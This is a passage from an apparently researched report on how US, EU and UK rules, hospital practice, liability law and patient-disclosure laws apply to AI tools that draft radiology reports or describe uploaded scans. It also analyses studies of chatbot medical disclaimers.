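Regulators could instead look at how people use a product, because a patient with a missed pneumothorax is in the same danger regardless of the product's terms of service. The present rule also puts the heavier burden on the products with better evidence, since only specialised models need clearance. In the two blind comparisons that included a chatbot, radiologists preferred the reports of a good specialised model. The rule may also discourage useful testing, because a company that advertised its chatbot's accuracy on chest X-rays would be creating evidence of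 a medical purpose.

Nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything people might do with it. Doctors also use search engines and ordinary cameras at work, and few people would want the FDA to clear those. To know how people were using a chatbot, a company would have to monitor private conversations, and the easiest way for it to comply might be to refuse every medical image. That would also block harmless requests, such as a student asking what a labelled diagram shows.

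The FDA also faces a legal obstacle, since it can regulate only what the statute defines as a device. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the agency to keep to that definition. The Chamber represents both device makers and developers of foundation models (the large general models on which other products are built), so its members have an interest in what the FDA regulates.

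The FDA could regulate some of the ways people actually use chatbots without a new law. If a company adds a button for uploading scans or advertises its chatbot as a second opinion, the agency can treat that as evidence of a medical purpose. But rules based on the maker's intention cannot easily cover patients who upload scans to an ordinary chatbot on their own initiative.

### What the FDA had cleared by December 2026

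By the start of December 2026, the FDA had apparently not cleared any general tool for drafting whole radiology reports from images. Several companies had a "breakthrough" designation, which gives them more contact with the agency and faster review but does not allow them to sell the product.

| Product | What it does | US status |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Detects and locates suspected abnormalities | Cleared, September 2026 |
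| DeepHealth breast ultrasound tool | Describes lesions and generates a report | Cleared |
| HOPPR Presto | Drafts reports from other AI models' findings | On sale, June 2026 |
| Cognita CXR | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation, March 2026 |
| Aidoc First Read | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Breakthrough designation, June 2026 |
| Harrison.ai's drafting software | Drafts radiology reports | Breakthrough designation, November 2026 |

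DeepHealth's ultrasound tool comes closest to an exception. According to Healthcare Dive, it describes a lesion's shape, orientation and margin and generates a report with key findings, while the radiologist keeps control of the final assessment. DeepHealth submitted study data to the FDA and used the 510(k) clearance route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The tool deals only with breast lesions, a much narrower job than describing everything on a chest X-ray.

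It may also fill in a template rather than compose free text, since MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. DeepHealth's chest X-ray product is built on a foundation model, but *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes clearance to detect and locate abnormalities, not to write about them.

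HOPPR's Presto takes findings from AI models that the radiology practice has chosen and puts them into each radiologist's usual template (*HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). The FDA's guidance treats a summary of findings from legally marketed detection software as medical information, not as an image, which may be why HOPPR can sell Presto. The draft report can contain only what the chosen models were built to find.

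Tools that describe the whole image are still experimental. In June 2026, companies could not sell them without FDA authorisation, although some radiology practices were already using them in research studies with ethics approval (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). Aidoc is developing First Read to report more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*), but its breakthrough designation applies to only four life-threatening ones.

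The published evidence for these tools is mostly about speed. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports an 18% improvement in efficiency from Cognita's preliminary data. Harrison.ai's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), claims that drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. Northwestern's drafts saved 15.5% in a working hospital, so Harrison.ai's 49% may be lower in routine use.

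Harrison.ai also reports that its drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist missed, across 14 types of urgent finding. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many false findings the drafts added or whether radiologists would have accepted the correct ones. By the company's count, only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation.

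South Korea's regulator has gone further than the FDA, with its approval of M4CXR in June 2026.

### Why a whole report is hard to approve

Makers of older radiology software usually had to show that it could detect one finding. A tool that drafts reports may mention thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and perhaps a change since the last scan. Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that testing every one would be "infeasible".

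False findings also add up. If a tool checks a healthy patient for n findings and has the same specificity s for each, the chance that its report contains at least one false finding is:

1 − sⁿ

| Specificity for each finding | Four findings | 100 findings |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 10% |

This assumes the errors are independent, but they probably cluster in difficult images, which would leave more reports without errors. Even so, a specificity that is excellent for a single alarm can be far too low for a full report.

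On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked the public how it should regulate generative AI in medical devices. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) acknowledged that these devices may carry risks that older AI devices do not. The discussion paper is not guidance, and it poses 26 questions, according to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Katten, a law firm, describes two of its main ideas:

- **Two measures of risk.** The evidence that the FDA expects would depend on how clinically significant the output is and how independently the device acts.
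- **A competency assessment.** Loosely modelled on the training of doctors, it would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use.

Under the first idea, a draft that a radiologist edits would presumably count as lower risk than a report sent straight to a patient. That is reasonable only to the extent that radiologists catch the mistakes, and the drafting studies have not measured how often they do. The second idea would avoid testing thousands of findings separately, but the benchmark would need many ordinary scans, because a model that passes on hard cases may still fail on easy ones.

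The FDA received more than 500 comments, and *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, describes their advice as conflicting. Patients, hospitals and device makers all took part, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The American Medical Association wants oversight to depend on risk. Some lawyers doubt that the agency has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

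The FDA has refused a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology software from review. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company argued that the American process is so burdensome that companies offer narrower products in the United States than in Europe. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency replied that holding one clearance does not prove a company is good at developing such software. The agency suggested that makers use change plans instead.

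### Planned changes and silent ones

A change plan lets a company improve a cleared device without returning to the FDA each time. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the final guidance, issued in August 2025. The company sets out in advance the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. For example, a maker of X-ray software might plan to retrain its model on films from a new brand of scanner, and promise to release the new version only if its sensitivity and specificity stay above stated limits. Changes outside the plan may need a new submission.

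The FDA's broader advice on AI devices is less settled. In January 2025 the agency published a 67-page draft on managing these devices from design to everyday use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The final version is on the FDA's "B-list" of planned guidance, which is for lower priorities.

A change plan works best when the device maker controls the model. A company that builds a reporting tool on GPT-6 cannot describe changes that OpenAI has not yet decided to make. The discussion paper therefore raises the possibility of monitoring the foundation model as well as the finished device. It also suggests that model developers could file technical information with the FDA for device makers to refer to. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still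 have to show that its product was safe and effective.

Hospitals that use a chatbot directly have even less protection. The company can replace the model, rewrite its hidden instructions or change how it shrinks images without changing the product's name. In the Stanford experiments, small changes in wording brought back invented descriptions, and GPT-5.2 handled missing charts worse than GPT-5.1 had.

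After an update, the hospital's earlier tests apply only to the old version, and repeating them takes a lot of work. If a hospital checks n reports and none contains a serious false finding, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If 300 reports contain none, the hospital can therefore rule out a rate much above 1%. In a department that reports 50,000 X-rays a year, a 1% rate would mean 500 reports with a serious false finding, and the hospital would have to check another 300 reports after every update to rule out a much higher rate.

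Developer interfaces usually let a customer keep using a specific dated version of a model, which avoids most unannounced changes until the company retires that version. A hospital whose staff use the ordinary website cannot do this. With an open model such as MedGemma, a hospital can keep its own copy unchanged for as long as it likes.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, too, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Regulators look for that purpose in the label, instructions and sales material. The regulation's preamble excludes general-purpose software even when people use it in healthcare, so general-purpose chatbots fall outside the device rules, much as they do in the United States.

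Under EU rules, software that informs diagnosis belongs at least in class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upwards, an independent assessor called a notified body must review the product. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained the CE mark it needed to sell ChestLink in the EU. ChestLink reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds no abnormality, which is a far more limited task than describing disease in free text.

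The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI devices that need a notified body. The devices must be designed to allow effective human oversight and to help overseers stay alert to automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. Either way, they do not yet bind hospitals as of December 2026. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties, mainly to document their models, but these don't require them to show that a model can read a scan.

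In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 use the same test of intended purpose. They are based on older European rules that allow makers of some diagnostic software to put it on the market without an outside assessment. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

### What hospitals have to do themselves

Clearance shows that a product worked on the maker's test cases, which may differ from a particular hospital's patients. Huang and colleagues report that radiology guidance on generative AI therefore calls for local validation, human oversight and continued monitoring, and their own review reaches similar conclusions. In 2024, five radiology societies, including the American College of Radiology and the European Society of Radiology, jointly advised hospitals to test AI tools before use and keep checking their performance afterwards.

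For a drafting tool, local validation means running it on a sample of the hospital's own images, including normal ones, and counting omissions, false findings and unsupported statements separately. The hospital should also count the cases in which the tool produced nothing. If the hospital keeps a private set of images with known findings, staff can test every update on it and compare the results with the previous version's.

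Oversight works better when one named doctor is responsible for each report. If a trainee edits the draft and a consultant signs it, each may assume the other checked it against the image. The hospital also needs someone with the authority to switch the tool off, since a fault in a new version could affect hundreds of reports before any one radiologist noticed a pattern.

### Who is liable for a false draft

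A radiologist who signs a report generally takes responsibility for all of it, including sentences that a model wrote. In the United States, an injured patient would usually sue the doctor and the hospital for negligence, and the court would ask whether the doctor had been as careful as a competent colleague would have been. Blaming the AI is a weak defence if the image plainly shows a normal heart and the doctor signed a report describing it as enlarged. A subtle mistake that many careful radiologists would also have made is easier to defend.

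The developer may also be liable, depending partly on the product's stated purpose. If a hospital uses a cleared product as its label directs and the product is defective, the patient or the hospital can seek compensation from the manufacturer. If a doctor pastes a scan into a chatbot whose terms prohibit clinical use, the developer can argue that it warned against this, and the doctor and the hospital are more likely to bear the cost.

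The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but need not prove that the developer was careless. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it, as well as what its maker intended. A chatbot developer will therefore find it difficult to argue that nobody could have foreseen patients and doctors uploading X-rays.

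A model's drafts can become evidence. If a radiologist deletes a draft's mention of a nodule and the patient later turns out to have cancer, the stored draft will show that the radiologist had the warning and removed it. Radiologists who know this may leave doubtful findings in to protect themselves, which would lead to more unnecessary scans.

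## What patients are told when AI describes their images

A patient who uploads a scan to ChatGPT knows that a machine is describing it but may not know how often such descriptions are wrong. When a clinic's software drafts the report, the patient may not know that AI was involved.

### How many people upload their scans

By early March 2026, 13% of American adults, roughly 35 million people, had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes to an AI tool, according to a survey by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The survey did not count scans separately, so the share who have uploaded one is probably lower. The Decoder reports that a growing number of people are doing so but gives no figure. In KFF's survey, 65% of those who had uploaded medical information said they were concerned about its privacy.

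The uploaders made up 41% of people who use AI for health information, which implies that about 32% of adults use AI for this purpose. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports a similar figure, 34%, from a June survey, and 20% had used a chatbot to understand lab results. OpenAI's figures are higher. Dodds reports in *The Independent* that the company estimates over 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, and that it found three in five American adults had used AI tools for healthcare in the past three months.

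In October 2024, Elon Musk invited people to submit X-rays, PET scans and MRIs to Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. It lets users connect their medical records and ask about test results, although OpenAI describes its models as unsuitable for interpreting CT scans.

There are few well-documented cases in which an uploaded scan clearly helped or harmed someone. Surveys record only what users believe happened. Among Americans who had used AI for health information, 46% told West Health that it made them more confident when talking to a doctor or nurse, 22% that it helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19% that it helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. The last figure may include people who were harmed, because someone who skipped a scan after false reassurance would not yet know they needed it.

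### Disclaimers from 2022 to 2025

A chatbot can at least warn the user that it is not a doctor. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often chatbot models did so. The test items were 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?", and 500 written questions based on common internet searches. Each model received every item three times through its developer interface.

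An answer counted as containing a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to see a doctor did not count. The researchers collected all the answers between February and April 2025, so the years in the table are the models' release years.

| Models released in | Written questions: answers with a disclaimer, % | Images: answers with a disclaimer, % |
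|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3 | none tested |
| 2023 | 12.4 | 19.6 |
| 2024 | 7.5 | not given |
| 2025 | 0.97 | 1.05 |

The averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its written answers. The 2025 figure for images also conflicts with the paper's own results for the four models released that year:

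| Model | Mammograms, % | Chest X-rays, % | Skin images, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.9 | 68.8 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of these 12 percentages is 10.4%, about ten times the published 1.05%. Without Gemini, the average is 0.3%. Disclaimers had therefore almost disappeared from three companies' newest models, but not from Google's. Its rate on chest X-rays was higher than the 54.1% of Gemini 1.5 Flash a year earlier.

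The clearest evidence of the decline in disclaimers comes from GPT-4o, which included one with 11.7% of mammograms in its May 2024 version, 1.7% in August and none in November. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the reason, because companies do not publish how they design these warnings.

Models included disclaimers more often with high-risk images, such as suspicious mammograms and images of pneumonia or malignant skin lesions, than with low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo included them 52% of the time for mammograms in the most suspicious category. If a model adds a disclaimer because it detects something serious, a patient whose cancer it misses is less likely to get one.

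### Why other counts are so different

Later studies have found far more warnings, partly because they defined warnings differently. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, which counted advice to see a doctor, found a disclaimer or a referral in 99% of written answers.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, also counted such advice. In November 2025 they tested ten chatbots, through their ordinary websites, on questions about low back pain. The advice appeared in 207 of 250 written answers (82.8%) but only 14 of 50 answers about images (28%). The image test had just five cases, and three of them asked for a radiology report. Real radiology reports do not tell the reader to consult a doctor, so a model imitating one may leave that advice out.

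*Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, 76.8% of Gemini's and 60.0% of Claude's. Its definition of a disclaimer was close to the Stanford one, so the definition does not fully explain the difference in results. The wording of the questions, the version of the model and how the researchers accessed it could also have contributed.

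These percentages also don't measure how useful the warnings were. The Stanford definition would count "I am not a doctor", which tells patients something they already know. It would not count a warning that the chatbot had seen only one of the hundreds of slices in an MRI scan, which would tell patients why its answer might be wrong, or "ask your doctor for the radiologist's report", which would tell them what to do next.

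### When a clinic must tell the patient

Morton reports in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* that the Stanford researchers noted no consistent, enforceable rule requiring medical disclaimers across jurisdictions. Some places have disclosure laws, but these differ on whether a clinic must tell a patient about an AI draft that a radiologist has checked.

| Law | Patient asks a clinic's chatbot about a scan | Radiologist edits and signs an AI draft |
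|---|---|---|
| California, AB 3030 | Notice required | No notice required |
| Texas, SB 1188 | Notice required if a practitioner is using the chatbot for diagnosis | Notice probably required |
| Texas, HB 149 | Notice required | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Notice required | No notice required |

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to include a disclaimer when they use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. The message must say that AI generated it and give clear instructions for contacting a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay on display throughout an online chat. A summary by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) lists these requirements as existing law in August 2026.

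None of this applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The exemption covers the usual practice, in which a radiologist edits and signs the draft. The law does not define a review, so a doctor who reads the draft for sense without comparing it with the image might well qualify, although doing so would not catch a plausible false finding. LexBlog reports concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises clinics to keep review from becoming a "rubber stamp".

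The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, has no such exemption. It requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review every record created with it and to tell their patients that they use it. This presumably covers radiologists who work from AI drafts, but they rarely meet their patients, and the law does not specify when or in what words they should make the disclosure. Civil penalties are up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one.

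The state's second law, HB 149, is part of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* and has applied since January 2026. If a provider uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment", the patient must receive a notice by the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. But the notice must state that the person "is interacting with an artificial intelligence system", and patients don't interact with software that drafts reports on their X-rays.

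Interpretations of the law therefore differ. Pierce (2025), in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, published by the Texas Medical Association, interprets it as covering care in which the patient interacts with AI. The law firm AGG, in *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, interprets it as covering virtually any AI used in care. Patients cannot sue under HB 149, and a provider has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act.

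**European Union.** The AI Act's transparency rules (European Commission, *Article 50*) require developers to make sure that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, unless it is obvious. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) exclude from this rule cases where a person passes on the AI's output, as a doctor does with a report. They also treat the use of AI as obvious when only trained health professionals use the system to support diagnosis.

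The guidelines are stricter about chatbots that talk to patients. Under them, a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions or behind a link is not enough, whereas HB 149 explicitly allows a link. Chatbots that give health advice will probably need to repeat the notice during the conversation.

The AI Act has a separate duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, this duty covers only the systems listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes software for sorting emergency patients, but medical devices usually count as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so the duty would not normally apply to software that drafts X-ray reports. It does not start until December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The same page shows that the proposed delay to August 2028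 for AI in medical devices has become law.

The disclosure duties in the three American laws apply only to care providers, so they do not cover a patient at home who uploads a scan to an ordinary chatbot.

### Whether telling patients does any good

Telling people that AI helped write medical advice or messages tends to lower their opinion of them. In two experiments with 2,280 participants, Reis and colleagues (2024) gave everyone the same medical advice and changed only its stated source. People rated the advice as less reliable, and were less willing to follow it, when the label mentioned AI, even alongside a doctor. Cavalier and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect for replies to patients' messages. People were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had written the reply, but most were still satisfied. Neither study involved images, and a frightening scan result could produce a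 stronger reaction.

A hospital therefore has a reason to say nothing, but patients who later discover that a model drafted their report may feel deceived and may doubt the hospital's other reports as well. Patients also have a stake in whether they are told, since the scan shows their body and they suffer the consequences of a mistake. If they know about the draft, they can ask whether a radiologist examined the images or request a second reading.

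Patients can also catch some errors that a doctor may miss. Someone having their first chest X-ray knows that "unchanged since the previous film" must be wrong, and a patient can tell when a report mentions an operation they never had. Patients are more likely to question such a statement if they know that software may have invented it.

The main objection to routine notices is that they don't inform anyone. Suppose 3% of a hospital's reports contain a critical error, as 3% of the original reports did in the MAIRA-X study. If every report carries the same notice, a patient who reads it can't tell whether their own report is one of the 3%. People also stop reading notices they see everywhere, which the European Commission's guidelines call "banner blindness".

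Even when a chatbot adds a disclaimer to only some of its answers, those may not be the riskier ones. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested chatbots on ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful.

The objection is right about accuracy, but there is still a case for telling patients, who may reasonably want to know how a hospital produced their report even if knowing would not help them find a mistake. The objection does mean that a notice should not count as a safety measure and that it needs to come with something the patient can do. The instructions for reaching a human that California's law requires are probably more useful than its disclaimer, but the law requires neither when a radiologist has reviewed the report.

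### What the doctor needs to know

The doctor who receives the report can do more with details than the patient can. A useful disclosure would cover the model and its version, what the model received, how well it had done on this type of image, and which of its sentences the radiologist left unedited. For the invented 70-year-old with breathlessness, it might look like this:

| Item | Example | How it helps |
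|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Chest drafting model 2.3, installed 4 November 2026 | Shows whether an error began with an update |
| Images supplied | One frontal chest X-ray, received and opened | Rules out a failed upload and shows that the model had no side view |
| History supplied | Age and "short of breath"; no earlier films or reports | Shows that any comparison is baseless |
| Validation | Tested here on 300 chest X-rays of adults; not tested on children | Shows whether the test results apply to this patient |
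| Findings left unedited | "Enlarged heart"; "nodule unchanged since the previous film" | Shows which statements to check first |

The third row shows that the model had no earlier film, so the doctor can disregard "unchanged" in the last row and treat the nodule as possibly new. Without that disclosure, the doctor would have to search the patient's records to find out whether an earlier film existed.

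The validation entry has to be specific to the type of image, because a model can fail in opposite ways on different types, as GPT-5 did on pathology slides and dental films. A doctor would learn almost nothing from an entry that said only "validated for medical images".

Software could fill in most of these entries automatically, but the last is hard to do well. Northwestern's radiologists kept most of the wording of a typical chest X-ray draft, so marking everything they left unchanged would highlight most of the report, and doctors would soon ignore the marks. Marking only abnormal findings, measurements and comparisons would be better. Even then, the radiologist may have checked an unedited sentence carefully and found it correct, and marks can't show findings that the draft omitted.

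The Texas attorney general can demand some of this information after a complaint, including the types of data a system receives, the metrics used to evaluate it and its known limitations. Neither Texas law requires anyone to give those details to the doctor who reads the report.
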